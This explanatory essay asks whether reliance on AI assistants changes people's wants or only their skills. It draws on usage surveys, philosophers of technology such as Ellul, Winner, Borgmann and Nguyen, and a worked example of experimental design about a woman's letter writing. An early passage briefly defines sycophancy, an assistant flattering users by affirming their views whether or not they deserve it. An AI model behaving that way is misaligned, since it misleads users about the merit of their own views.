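# Does dependence on AI assistants change what people want, or only what they can do?

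## What would it mean for an AI assistant to change what someone wants?

An AI assistant is a general-purpose conversational AI system, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, that answers questions, gives advice, writes or takes actions for its user. A search engine returns links for the user to read, whereas an assistant returns an answer or a finished piece of writing. An assistant also stores past conversations, preferences and uploaded files, which makes switching to a rival harder, as Zou points out in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026).

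A recommender system does a narrower job than an AI assistant. It selects from existing videos, posts, songs or products and orders them for each user, usually by predicting what that user will click, watch or buy. An assistant can select too, but it can also argue, compose and carry out tasks. It can also flatter users through sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to affirm a user's views whether or not those views deserve it.

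People often worry that they will lose skills by relying on AI assistants. Whether this reliance also changes what they want is a separate question. A driver who can no longer find the way without a navigation app may still want to go to the same places.

### How many people use assistants, and for what

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). The number of distinct people may well be lower. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points to a 2025 footnote in which OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that their method, based on logins and browser cookies, can count one person more than once. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) put AI use at 17.8% of the world's working-age population in the first quarter of the year.

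In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February. About half used chatbots, about a quarter used them daily, and 4% said they used them almost constantly. Around four in ten adults looked up information with them, 38% of employed adults used them for work, one in ten adults used them for emotional support, and fewer used them for companionship. In Zou's online panel of 1,999 American users, however, about a third reported using an assistant for companionship, far more than the Pew figures suggest even among adults who use chatbots. People who take online surveys may be unusual, or respondents may have understood the two questions differently.

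OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) sorts messages into asking (the user wants information), doing (the user wants the assistant to produce something) and expressing (the user shares a view or feeling and wants nothing back). OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) finds that asking is the largest category outside work. At work, people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT do the task. Doing is the category most relevant to whether assistants change what people want, because the user gets a result without taking part in the activity that used to produce it.

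### What dependence means

Dependence is regular reliance on an assistant for something the user would otherwise do alone or with other people. The term does not imply a diagnosis. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), which is about software engineers, likewise treats dependence as functional, repeated use. It distinguishes this from overreliance, where people check less and accept wrong output, and from addiction, where use becomes central to someone's life, grows over time and causes distress when interrupted.

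Some researchers define dependence more narrowly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which classifies real conversations with an assistant, does not count long technical sessions as dependency. It also excludes consulting AI across many areas of life, provided the user still functions independently and has other resources. That makes sense for a study looking for harm, but the broader definition is more useful for a question about wants, since healthy use might change them too.

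Overreliance is better studied than changes in what people want, and it has a fairly clear threshold. In research on AI advice, according to *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), users over-rely when they accept output that is wrong or harmful. This threshold doesn't help identify changes in goals, because a user could come to care less about writing letters even if every letter the assistant drafted were excellent.

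Questionnaires on dependence don't settle much about whether people's wants change either. The LLM-D12 distinguishes instrumental dependency (relying on the system for tasks and decisions) from relationship dependency (treating it as company). Its items in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version* (2026) include whether people feel less confident making decisions without the assistant, and whether they turn to it for decisions they could make alone with some effort. When *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) asked young adults what AI dependence is, they described constant use, efficiency, handing tasks over, and losing ability and confidence. All of this concerns habit, confidence and skill, and a person could agree with most of it and still want exactly what they wanted before. One LLM-D12 item, about feeling more rewarded when finishing tasks with the assistant, comes closer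 to measuring a change in wants, but people can enjoy an easier way of working and keep the same goals. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such measures, recommends keeping reliance, trust and dependency separate, and a change in goals would need its own measure too.

### Skills, preferences, goals and values

A skill is an ability that someone can have without wanting to use it, such as parallel parking. A preference is a disposition to choose one option over another when cost, information and ability are the same for both. Someone who chooses tea when tea and coffee are both free and within reach prefers tea, but someone who chooses tea because the coffee machine is broken may prefer coffee.

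An instrumental goal is something a person wants as a means to something else, such as catching the 7.40 train to get to a meeting at work on time. A final end is something a person wants for its own sake, as a parent wants her child to be happy. A rough test is whether the person would still want the thing if they could get its result another way. If the meeting moves online, the wish to catch the train goes away, but someone who loves playing the piano still wants to play after buying a perfect recording of the piece.

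Value priorities are broader. They are the relative weight a person gives to large aims, such as achievement or caring for others. Two sisters may both value career and family, but only one would turn down a promotion to stay near their ageing father.

It is important to distinguish instrumental goals from final ends, because instrumental goals ought to change when tools do. People with washing machines no longer try to keep Monday free for laundry, and nobody thinks their character has changed. Saying that a tool has changed someone's final ends or value priorities is a much bigger claim. But the distinction is hard to apply because many activities are both means and ends. Cooking dinner is a way to get fed, and some people also value it for its own sake.

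### Finding out what someone wants

The obvious way to find out what someone wants is to ask them, which yields a stated preference. The alternative is to watch what they choose and infer a revealed preference. The two often conflict. In Zou's survey, more than 80% of users said they were concerned about how their conversation data is used, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection. On a quick reading, this behaviour suggests that people don't really care.

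Zou thinks this reading is wrong. Roughly 60% of users did not know whether their assistant trains on their conversations. Those who did know used, on average, about a third of a protective tool more on a count from zero to five, with concern and demographics held constant. An extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with half that difference. Zou concludes that lack of information, rather than people's preferences, holds them back. This is plausible but uncertain, because the survey was taken at a single point in time and the people who care most about privacy may be the ones who look up the policy. Still, when users don't know the policy, their failure to protect themselves is weak evidence that they don't care about privacy.

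Growth in use calls for the same caution. Six months after signing up, users send 50% more messages a day than at the start and have tried twice as many kinds of task, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Perhaps they have come to want more help. Perhaps they have only found out what the product can do. (The number of tasks a person has ever tried also cannot fall.)

People also have desires about their desires. A smoker who wants a cigarette has a first-order desire. If she also wishes she did not want it, she has a second-order desire, a notion the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made central to his account of free will in 1971. One kind of desire can change over time without the other, so someone who loses the urge to read novels may regret it or may not mind.

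### Ana's letters

Suppose Ana used to write ten letters a month to friends. Now she writes three herself, and an AI assistant drafts the other seven, which she reads over and sends. Has she come to want something different? At least five explanations fit the change in her behavior.

- Writing now costs more relative to the alternative. A letter takes her as long as it ever did, but a draft takes five minutes, so writing means giving up time she could otherwise keep.
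- She believes the drafts are better than what she would write, and she wants her friends to have the better letter.
- She has lost the knack. The sentences come slowly and she dislikes the result.
- Writing is no longer on her mind. A draft appears when she opens her mail, and the thought of doing it herself never comes up.
- She no longer cares to write. Give her a free afternoon, her old fluency and an accurate view of the drafts, and she would still let the assistant do it.

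Only the last is a change of preference in the strict sense, and we can't identify it by counting letters. Suppose Ana would willingly spend 50 minutes to have a letter reach a friend. Writing one takes 40 minutes, and checking a draft from the assistant takes 5. The writing itself is worth a further *w* minutes to her, because she enjoys it or thinks a friend deserves it. Before the assistant, she could only write a letter or send none, so she wrote whenever 50 + *w* − 40 was above zero. Now she can also send the assistant's draft, which is worth 50 − 5, so she writes the letter herself only when *w* is above 35.

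Suppose *w* has always been 60 for Ana's three closest friends and 25 for the other seven. She writes ten letters before the assistant and three after it because she now has an easier alternative, though her wants have not changed. Now suppose instead that *w* used to be 60 for all ten friends and dropped to 25 for seven of them during her months with the assistant. She again goes from ten letters to three, but this time she has come to care less.

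The remaining explanations fit into the same sum. If she has lost the knack of writing, the 40 goes up. If she believes the drafts are better, the 50 goes up, but only for the draft. If writing no longer occurs to her, she never does the sum. Timing would give an observer a hint, since an easier alternative should change her behavior at once and a fading attachment should change it gradually, but skills and habits of attention also fade slowly.

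Before she had the assistant, Ana would have written all ten letters even if *w* had been zero, because writing was the only way to get a letter to a friend, so the number of letters didn't show how much she cared about writing them. With an assistant, people can get the result without doing the activity, so a weak attachment to the activity can become visible for the first time and look new, even though it was there all along.

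Asking Ana what she wants gives some evidence of whether it has changed. In Zou's survey, people who declined AI in creative work mainly said they wanted to do the work themselves, while those who declined it for companionship mainly cited distrust. But Ana may say she loves writing because she thinks of herself as the sort of friend who writes, or she may blame a busy month without having noticed any change in what she wants. She might also wish she still wanted to write, which would help determine whether the change is a loss to her.

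The explanations can also combine. Ana might start using drafts only to save time, get rusty, enjoy writing less as a result, and eventually stop caring about it. Her preferences would then really have changed, because writing had become harder for her.

### Terms for reading the experiments

To tell the explanations apart, researchers need to equalise cost, information and ability in an experiment and then observe what people choose. Comparing letter writers who use assistants with those who don't is not enough, because people already tired of letters may be the first to take up an assistant. Randomly assigning who gets the assistant deals with this problem, because any other initial differences between the two groups are then due to chance. Researchers can also preregister the study, which means recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data. This makes it harder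 to run twenty comparisons and report only the one that worked.

The standardised effect size *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread within a group. If people without an assistant rate their wish to write letters at 5.0 out of 7 on average, people with one rate it at 4.7, and the standard deviation is 1.5, then *d* is 0.2. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. At 0.2 the groups overlap heavily. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 58% of the higher group score above the lower group's average, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

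For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers often report an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 20% of assistant users and 10% of other people give up letters, the odds are 0.25 and 0.11, and the odds ratio is 2.25. Assistant users are then twice as likely to give up letters. But the ratio is also 2.25 if 60% of assistant users and 40% of other people give them up, and then assistant users are only one and a half times as likely to do so.

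## What do philosophers of technology say tools do to human ends?

Long before AI assistants existed, philosophers argued that tools change what people want. Their examples were school tests, speed-reading courses and central heating. They mostly wrote about whole civilisations and rarely said what evidence would prove them wrong. But their arguments also contain claims about individuals, and at least five of these apply to someone who depends on an AI assistant.

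### Ellul on the search for efficiency

In *The Technological Society*, the French law professor Jacques Ellul (1954) used the word "technique" for any standardised way of reaching a result fixed in advance, with or without machinery. Production lines, diet plans and methods for getting babies to sleep are all techniques in this sense. He argued that modern societies look for the most efficient method in every field, including those that people once left to instinct, tradition or chance.

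Ellul thought the search for the best method changes ends as well as means. People begin with a broad end, such as education, assume everyone knows what it means, and concentrate on finding the best method. To compare methods they need a measure, but any measure misses some results, and those results can't affect which method they choose. Eventually nobody asks about them, and in practice education comes to mean whatever is measured. In his 1964 foreword to Ellul's book, the sociologist Robert K. Merton described the outcome as "continually improved means to carelessly examined ends".

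In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner describes American college entrance tests that didn't measure writing because a computer could score them only if students answered by filling in squares with a pencil. An official at the testing organisation reported teachers saying that if the tests left writing out, schools would stop valuing it and teachers would stop requiring it. Schools could therefore stop valuing writing without anyone deciding it was unimportant.

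The *narrowing claim* applies this to individuals. It holds that people drop the ends a tool serves badly and so pursue a narrower range of ends. Ellul's own claim is slightly different, because he was worried about ends that efficiency can't measure, and an AI assistant may serve some of those fairly well. It can write a passable wedding toast, for example, though nobody can measure how good a toast is. There are also ends with easily checked results, such as unblocking a drain, that an assistant can't achieve. Both claims apply to an end like keeping a sick friend company, which has no measurable output and which an assistant can't do for anyone, so ends of that sort are a good place to look for narrowing.

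Assistants could also have the opposite effect. If writing up the minutes of a meeting takes five minutes instead of an hour, people have more time for the sick friend. Ellul would presumably reply that they will spend the saved time writing up more meetings, but that prediction could be wrong.

Critics usually object that Ellul is a technological determinist, meaning that he thinks technology develops by its own logic and carries society along with it. Some passages do read that way, such as his claim that someone who picks the most efficient method isn't really choosing, because "a machine could effect the same operation". But people often turn down efficient methods, as when they knit jumpers that cost more than the ones in the shops.

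Winner defends Ellul by pointing out that, in Ellul's account, people want, think and decide at every step, and technique advances only by satisfying social needs. In this reading, adapting to technique has corrupted people's desires, but they still have those desires, and the desires still matter. This is more plausible but harder to test. If the knitter's and the shopper's desires could both be corrupt, no choice either makes would count against Ellul. The narrowing claim avoids this problem, since a person's range of ends either shrinks or doesn't.

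### Winner on ends that fit the means

Winner thinks that tools often shape the ends people use them for. He calls this reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". In the ordinary picture of tool use, someone has an end in mind, picks a suitable tool, uses it and judges the result against the original end. Winner thinks this is the exception in modern life.

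Some of his examples are fairly harmless changes in instrumental goals. The wish to get around becomes a wish for a car, and the need to eat becomes a need for a refrigerator, a stove and a convenient supermarket.

Other examples are changes in final ends, if Winner is right about them. Speed and efficiency make sense as standards for a machine, but he thinks people come to value them for their own sake and in places where they would once have seemed out of place. He picks on speed-reading courses, which treat reading as a way to take in as much information per minute as possible. Nietzsche, by contrast, advised readers to go for a walk and think about what they had read. (Winner invites his own readers to pause and come up with more examples, and warns them that this will hurt their reading speed.)

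Winner also suggests that the change begins at work, where jobs demand speed, accuracy and output. People get used to these standards in a central part of their lives and then apply them to the rest. He draws on the psychologist Kenneth Keniston, who thought that modern societies train the problem-solving, measuring side of the personality so hard that it crowds out playfulness and fantasy. Winner doesn't think the spread from work to leisure is inevitable. He allows that people might make "heroic efforts" to keep the two apart, but he finds it hard to see how they could succeed in the long run.

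The testable part of this is the *adaptation claim*, that people come to want what the tool readily supplies. An AI assistant readily supplies fluent, complete text quickly. If the claim is true, someone who uses an assistant for a year should come to care more about whether an email is prompt and polished, and less about whether it sounds like her. Winner's idea about work leads to the more specific prediction that people who hand over the most tasks at work should gradually come to prefer finished results at home too. Handing over more tasks at home wouldn't be enough to confirm this, because they may just have learned how much time it saves.

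If the adaptation claim is true, the American pragmatist John Dewey would have asked why anyone should mind. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939) he retells a comic story by the essayist Charles Lamb, in which people discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside. They like the taste so much that they keep building houses, shutting pigs in them and burning them down. Dewey's point is that this is absurd only because the value of an end depends on the means needed to reach it. If roast pork were worth having whatever it took to get it, there would be nothing wrong with the procedure. Sensible people look at what an end requires and what else it brings about, and then revise the end. A student who gives up on becoming a concert pianist after finding out how much practice it takes has learned something about what she wants.

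I think no philosopher needs to deny that people revise their ends, and Winner doesn't. He says himself that people rarely start with a fixed end and then choose a tool for it. The disagreement is about how the revision happens. Dewey was defending people who compare the consequences of different ends and change their minds. Winner's speed-reader judges by words per minute and has never compared that with a slow afternoon and a walk. So Dewey's reply doesn't refute the descriptive claim that people adapt their ends to their tools, but it does mean that a changed end isn't enough to show that something has gone wrong.

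Dewey also doubted that people have fixed final ends, because whatever someone achieves becomes a means to something further. This is a bigger problem for a theory of what is ultimately worth wanting than for an experiment, which only needs to test whether someone currently wants to play the piano for its own sake.

### Sleepwalking

Winner thinks that societies mostly don't know when their ends are changing. In *Autonomous Technology* he compares modern technology to a constitution, because it lays down how people will live, and he imagines the American founders sleeping through the 1787 convention in Philadelphia. He calls this condition technological somnambulism, or sleepwalking. He developed the idea in *Technologies as Forms of Life* (1983), where he argues that technologies change how people live by restructuring the physical and social world. In his later book *The Whale and the Reactor*,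 he writes that people "willingly sleepwalk" through the process.

Winner blames the public's sleepwalking about technology on the belief that tools are neutral. People who hold that belief ask only whether someone has used a technology well or badly, and by the time that question comes up, the design has already settled much of what matters. He explicitly offers sleepwalking as an alternative to determinism, because a public that started paying attention could choose differently.

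The *unnoticed-change claim* is that individuals' ends change, or their range of ends shrinks, without their being aware of it. Winner's claim is different because it concerns the public. The public is hardly asleep, in his sense, about AI assistants, since newspapers and parliaments have argued about them ever since ChatGPT came out in 2022. But a person could follow all of those arguments and still miss a change in herself. Someone might also know that she no longer cares about writing letters without ever having discussed it with anybody.

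The claim that people don't notice their wants changing can be true only if their wants do change. Researchers would first have to find a change, and then find that the people who had changed thought they hadn't. They would also have to separate people who hadn't noticed from people who had noticed and didn't mind, since people in both groups may say little about it until someone asks.

### Borgmann's hearth

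The philosopher Albert Borgmann started from Martin Heidegger's argument, made in the 1950s, that modern technology is a way of seeing the world. Heidegger called it *Gestell*, usually translated as "enframing." Everything appears as stock to order up and use, so that the Rhine, for example, becomes a supply of water power. Borgmann thought Heidegger had overlooked how sharply devices separate ends from means.

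Borgmann's main example in *The Difference Between Things and Devices*, a chapter of his 1984 book *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life*, is heating. He calls something "available" if it is instantaneous, ubiquitous, safe and easy. Warmth was not available in this sense in Montana a century earlier. Somebody first had to fell trees, saw and split the logs, haul and stack the wood, and light the stove in the morning. Some rooms stayed cold anyway, and the stove could burn people or set the house on fire.

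In Borgmann's example, a wood stove heated the room and also gave each member of the family a part in the household's work. The mother built the fire, the children kept the firebox full and the father cut the wood. The family gathered around the stove, which was cold in the morning, and their day began as its warmth spread. Borgmann calls an object like this a "thing", and he thinks it is inseparable from the skills and company that go with it.

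Central heating is what Borgmann calls a device, because it supplies warmth and nothing else. A device has a commodity, which is what the device is for, and machinery, which produces the commodity. The machinery can change completely, from coal to gas, and the family will hardly notice as long as the rooms stay warm. The machinery also tends to shrink or disappear from view, because a device is more convenient when it needs less attention. Borgmann calls this pattern the device paradigm. He also saw it in the computers of his time, which were becoming "friendly". He took that as a sign of how wide the gap had grown between what everyone could do with computers and what almost nobody understood about them.

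Ana's assistant fits the pattern well. The letter to her friend is the commodity, and the machinery is a computer system she never sees, which the company can replace overnight. The assistant fits less well when she argues with it over five drafts, because she is then using her own skill and attention.

Borgmann was mainly worried about what devices do to focal practices, which he named after the Latin word for hearth. These are activities such as running, playing music or cooking for friends, which take effort and skill and help give a life its centre. He thought only some effort is worth preserving. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Albert Borgmann (1937-2023)*, he counted dying of cholera as a bad burden and preparing a meal for friends and family as a good one. He also thought a focal practice has value beyond the feeling it produces. He imagined a jogger whose employer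 offers her a perfect simulator in place of her runs in the mountains. Borgmann thought she would still lose something, because she could switch the run on and off and would no longer be dealing with a real place.

The *displacement claim* is that getting a result from a device leads people to give up the practice that used to produce it, and then to lose the wish to take part in it. Plausibly, fewer people take part in a practice once they can get its result some other way. It is less clear that they also lose the wish, and the hearth example doesn't settle it. Families gathered around the stove partly because the other rooms were freezing. If they scattered once the bedrooms were warm, perhaps they had never cared much about gathering, just as Ana could have written ten letters a month without enjoying any of them. And plenty of people with central heating pay for a fireplace they don't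 need for warmth, so the wish for a fire seems to have long outlasted the need for one.

### What displacement would lose

Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) draws a distinction that clarifies the possible loss. He imagines an adult teaching chess to a bright seven-year-old who has no particular wish to learn, offering sweets for playing and more for winning. As long as the child plays only for sweets, the child has every reason to cheat if nobody will find out. With luck, the child eventually comes to value what chess itself offers, such as a kind of analytical skill and strategic imagination. Cheating then makes no sense, because it can't provide what the child now values.

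Sweets, money and fame are external goods of chess because people can get them in other ways. The skill and imagination that chess involves are internal goods, which people can get only by playing chess or something very like it. An AI assistant can supply many external goods of writing, such as a grade for an essay or a letter for a friend, but it can't supply the internal goods to someone who doesn't write.

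MacIntyre adds that only people with experience of a practice can judge its internal goods. This has an awkward consequence for research. Someone who never took up writing, because an assistant was always there to do it, may say quite sincerely that she isn't missing anything, and her answer would be weak evidence either way. People who wrote for years and then stopped are better witnesses. (MacIntyre was choosier than most about what counts as a practice: he included farming but not planting turnips. For testing the displacement claim, it is enough that some of an activity's rewards come from taking part.)

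Critics often accuse Borgmann of nostalgia, and they have a point. Tending a stove before dawn was hard work that somebody had to do, and Borgmann concedes that people often found it a burden. His other long example is rosier, and comes from a 1923 memoir by George Sturt, the last in a line of English wheelwrights. Sturt's shop built carts to suit the soil and hills of each farm, often to a sixteenth of an inch. When machines arrived, he wrote, the results became more reliable but the work became less interesting to the men, and no wage could make up for the lost satisfaction. But Sturt was the employer, and his men might have remembered it differently and might have preferred the wage.

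The displacement claim does not depend on nostalgia. It requires only that people who have a device want to take part less than they would without it, which could be true even if the past was miserable. The charge of nostalgia is even weaker against Winner. Alfred Nordmann writes that for Winner there is no "back to nature", and that the way forward most likely involves more and better technologies.

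The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek has a different objection. He thinks critics like Borgmann wrongly assume that people have values of their own until technology interferes. His best-known example, from *Moralizing Technology* (2011), is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. A scan shows expectant parents the fetus as a possible patient, and it may reveal a raised risk of Down's syndrome. They then have to make a decision that earlier generations of parents never faced. The scan has shaped what they are responsible for and perhaps what they care about, but it hasn't corrupted an earlier decision, because they had never had to make one. Verbeek concludes that people should give up on keeping their values free of technology and try to influence how it shapes them.

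He has also argued, in reply to Borgmann, that devices can draw people into activities. A recording may lead someone to take up the piano, and an assistant that patiently explains a proof could get a student interested in mathematics. Tests therefore need to allow for the possibility that an assistant strengthens or weakens the wish to take part. The effect may well differ between someone who asks for an explanation and someone who asks for the finished homework.

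### Nguyen on value capture

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes what he calls value capture, most fully in a 2024 article of that name. Someone whose values are rich, subtle and hard to put into words enters a setting that offers her a simplified version of them, usually a number. The simplified version then takes over her thinking about what to do. For instance, she might buy a Fitbit to get healthier and a year later be trying to maximise her step count, even on days when her knees hurt and she would be better off in bed.

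Another of his examples, based on research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, is the published rankings of American law schools. Applicants once had to work out what they wanted from a legal education, because schools had different goals. Once there was a single ranking, many aimed for the highest-ranked school that would take them.

Nguyen's step-count example resembles Winner's story about tests and writing, but Nguyen adds an argument about who does the thinking. Part of valuing health is working out what it means for you, given your body and your other commitments, and this work is never quite finished. People who adopt a step count pass the work on to the designers of the measure, who couldn't fit it to each person because they needed a number that would mean the same thing for everybody.

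The *delegation claim*, which draws on this part of Nguyen's argument, is that people hand over the judgement of what is worth wanting as well as the work of getting it. An AI assistant can take in a thousand words about someone's circumstances and reply with qualifications instead of a number, so the simplification that worries Nguyen may be milder than it is with a Fitbit. But people can ask an assistant about more than fitness, including whether to get married, so they have more opportunities to delegate.

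Asking for advice differs from delegating in that the person's own weighing still makes a difference. Suppose a woman has a job offer that would take her away from her ageing father. If she asks an assistant what flights home would cost, she is collecting facts. If she asks whether her career or her father should matter more, and acts on the answer without weighing it herself, she has delegated the judgement. She might instead disagree with half of the reply and end up clearer about what she thinks, much as people hope to after talking to a good friend. The transcripts and her decision could look much the same in these last two cases.

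Nguyen doesn't think simple, borrowed goals are always bad. In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), he argues that part of the pleasure of a game is taking on a clear artificial goal for an evening. Players care intensely about winning until the game ends. Value capture is different because people carry the goal into the rest of their lives. So one question about people who adopt an assistant's view of what matters is whether they can set it aside afterwards.

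### What experiments on individuals can't reach

All five claims leave out much of what these philosophers said, because much of it is about institutions. According to *Confronting the Technological Society* in The New Atlantis, Ellul argued in one essay that technique as a whole has outgrown human control, even if people can govern individual technologies. A study finding that users stay firmly in charge of their assistants would therefore not contradict his main thesis.

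Winner says that one form of reverse adaptation is a property of large systems, including the people in them, and can't be found by looking at any individual within them. A large manufacturer or railway depends on customers, suppliers and laws that it doesn't control, which makes planning risky, so it extends its control to reduce the risk. Following the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, Winner describes firms that buy up their suppliers, use their size to set prices, sign long contracts and influence the politicians who are supposed to regulate them. The system comes to manage the purposes it originally served, too. AI companies might do the same, but finding out would take work by economists and historians, and a trial that gives assistants to a thousand people would help very little.

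Borgmann's proposals for reform are also partly collective. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted public money for sports fields, jazz festivals and gathering places because he thought shared celebrations were too fragile to leave to private effort. Nguyen's law school applicants face a similar problem, because even those who ignore the rankings have to choose among schools that compete to rank well.

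Giving up a technology doesn't bring back the world that existed before it. A family that turns off its central heating this winter will have a cold house, and the children's friends will still be at home in their own warm bedrooms. If Ana stops using her assistant for a month, most of her friends may go on using theirs, and she may find little pleasure in writing long letters to people who reply with AI drafts. Researchers who found that her wish to write hadn't recovered still wouldn't know whether it would have recovered if her friends had stopped too. They could partly address this by assigning whole schools or towns instead of individuals, so that friends and classmates stop together, but they can't randomly assign whole civilisations. Evidence for claims on that scale has to come from comparing countries or generations, which differ in many ways besides their technology.

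## How can an experiment tell a changed preference from a changed skill?

Some economists would say there is never a changed preference to find. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that tastes are like the Rocky Mountains, stable over time and much the same from person to person. They thought that when people's behaviour changes, economists should look for a change in prices or incomes, and keep looking if they don't find one at first. On this view, Ana still cares about writing letters, but writing has become harder for her in some way that nobody has spotted yet.

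### Consumption capital

Stigler and Becker's best example is music. The economist Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music people hear, the more they tend to like it. Stigler and Becker attribute this to a growing skill rather than a change in taste. In their account, a listener wants "music appreciation", which she produces from her own time and skill. Listening builds the skill, and they call the accumulated skill "consumption capital".

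Suppose a newcomer gets two units of appreciation from an hour of string quartets, and after a few years of listening she gets six. A unit used to cost her 30 minutes and now costs 10. She consumes more appreciation because it has become cheaper, and her taste for it hasn't changed at all. (She may even spend fewer hours listening, if she doesn't want much more appreciation than she had before.)

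Heroin works the other way round in their account. Each dose reduces the user's capacity for euphoria, so the user may take more of the drug and get less out of it. They say habits save people from having to gather information and decide afresh every time, and advertising gives buyers information, true or false, about what a product will do for them. They can therefore answer every explanation of Ana's missing letters, including the one that seemed to be about preference. While the assistant writes for her, her stock of letter-writing capital runs down. An hour at her desk then gives her less pleasure than it used to, and she describes this as no longer caring to write.

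The argument proves that a rise or fall in how much people do something never shows by itself that their tastes have changed. It doesn't prove that tastes stay the same. Stigler and Becker acknowledge that their thesis can't be proved directly, and write that economists should judge it by how much it helps them explain. At the end they call it "trivial", since it only tells economists to apply their usual logic as widely as possible. A commentator for the Mises Institute objects that they have defined changes in taste out of existence. That is a little harsh, because their theory makes predictions. For instance, it predicts that a tax would cut the use of harmfully addictive goods only slightly, and the use of beneficially addictive ones, such as music, by much more. But someone could accept those predictions and still think that tastes sometimes change.

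Philosophers have been more willing to allow for this. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), separate derived preferences from fundamental ones. If you are choosing between two lottery tickets and learn that the left one will win, you start to prefer it, but only your derived preference has changed, because you already wanted a winning ticket. Dietrich and List (2011) point out that standard models of rational choice don't allow any other kind of change, and propose one that does. Bradley (2008), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, compares three models. In the first, preferences change only because people get new information. The second adds changes in their prior beliefs, and only the third lets their fundamental desires change as well. An experimenter could sensibly test these explanations in the same order, starting with the simplest.

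The definition of a preference requires holding ability equal, which causes a problem if ability includes the capacity to enjoy writing. Making Ana's ability the same as before would then guarantee that she enjoys writing as much as before, so a changed preference would be ruled out by definition. It's better to limit ability to what a researcher can measure without asking what Ana wants or watching what she chooses: how long a letter takes her, how often she starts again, and whether her friends can tell it from her old ones. If all of these are back to normal and she still doesn't want to write, Stigler and Becker could say that she has lost some further, invisible stock of capital, but this would just be another name for not wanting to write.

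### Bringing Ana's letters back

Suppose Ana wrote ten letters a month herself before she had an AI assistant, and three once she had one. A researcher takes the assistant away, and she writes seven. After a refresher lesson, she writes nine. The obvious interpretation is that she had stopped writing four letters herself because using the assistant was easier, two because her skill had declined, and one because of either habit or a changed preference.

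Ana's earlier sum shows how this could happen. A letter reaching a friend is worth 50 minutes to her, and writing it herself is worth another *w* minutes. Writing used to take her 40 minutes, but she is out of practice and it now takes 60. Without the assistant, she writes whenever 50 + *w* − 60 is above zero, so *w* has to be above 10. Suppose *w* has always been 60 for her three closest friends, 25 for four others and 5 for the last three. When the assistant is taken away, she goes back to writing to those four. The lesson gets her back to 40 minutes, so a *w* of 5 is now enough and she should write to the last three as well, but she writes to only two of them. Perhaps it never occurs to her to write to the third, or perhaps she now cares less about writing to him, which would lower *w*. She may also like him less, so that a letter reaching him is worth less than 50 minutes to her.

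One of this decomposition's two weaknesses is that the result depends on which change comes first. If the researcher had given the lesson first and left the assistant in place, the number of letters Ana writes would not have changed, because checking a draft takes five minutes and writing would still have taken 40. Removing the assistant afterwards would have added six letters a month, and skill would have seemed not to matter, even though two of those letters need both changes. The researcher can fix this by randomly assigning people like Ana to four groups, with or without the assistant and with or without the lesson. Those who keep the assistant would write three letters a month whether or not they get the lesson. Those who lose it would write seven without the lesson and nine with it.

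The more serious weakness is that taking the assistant away can hide a change in preference, because writing is then the only way to get a letter to a friend. Suppose *w* for the four friends has dropped from 60 to 25. Ana would still go back to writing to them, and the researcher would attribute the whole loss to effort. Her return to writing shows only that she would rather write than send nothing, not how much she cares about the writing.

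To measure that, the researcher can give Ana the assistant back and vary how long a draft takes to check. Once her old speed is restored, she writes the letter herself whenever *w* is above 40 − *c*, where *c* is the number of minutes checking takes. If checking takes five minutes, she writes only if *w* is above 35, and if it takes 20, she writes if *w* is above 20. At 40 minutes the two options take the same time, so she writes if she values the writing at all. If *w* is 25, she will switch to writing once a draft takes more than 15 minutes to check. Repeating the task after a year of use would show whether her switching point had moved.

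The table sets out what each explanation predicts if it is the only one at work.

| Why Ana writes fewer letters | She loses the assistant | She then has a refresher lesson | She keeps the assistant but learns how good the drafts really are | Several months pass without the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts save her time | Letters return at once | No further change | No change | Letters stay back |
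| She overrates the drafts | Letters return at once | No further change | Letters return | Letters stay back |
| She has lost the knack | Some letters return | The rest return | No change | More return as she practises |
| Writing no longer occurs to her | Few return at first | Few more, unless the lesson reminds her | No change | Letters return gradually |
| She cares less about writing | Letters return if she still wants her friends to get one | No further change | No change | Her wish to write stays weak, unless practice revives it |

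The first and last rows can look identical, so the experiment also needs the checking task. Waiting is a poor way to tell habit from preference, because several months of writing might make Ana fond of it again. A weekly reminder would be better. If it brings the tenth letter back straight away, she had probably just stopped thinking of it.

### Heavy users may have been different from the start

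Very few people will ever take part in a trial like Ana's, and comparing heavy users of assistants with light users can't replace one, because the two groups may already have differed in how much they cared about writing. The economist James Heckman described this problem in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981), which asks why people who have experienced something once are more likely to experience it again. The experience may have changed them, which Heckman calls true state dependence. Or they may have been different all along, which he calls heterogeneity, and then the apparent effect of the experience is spurious.

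He illustrates the difference with urns of red and black balls. Here, a red ball can stand for a month of heavy assistant use. In one version, half the people have an urn with eight red balls and two black ones, half have the reverse, and everyone puts the ball back after drawing. Of those who draw red the first time, 68% will draw red the second time, compared with 32% of those who drew black, even though nobody's urn has changed. In another version, everyone starts with five balls of each colour, and those who draw red put the ball back and add six more red ones. Drawing red therefore raises their chance of drawing it again from 50% to 69%. A researcher who only sees that heavy users tend to remain heavy users can't tell which version is true.

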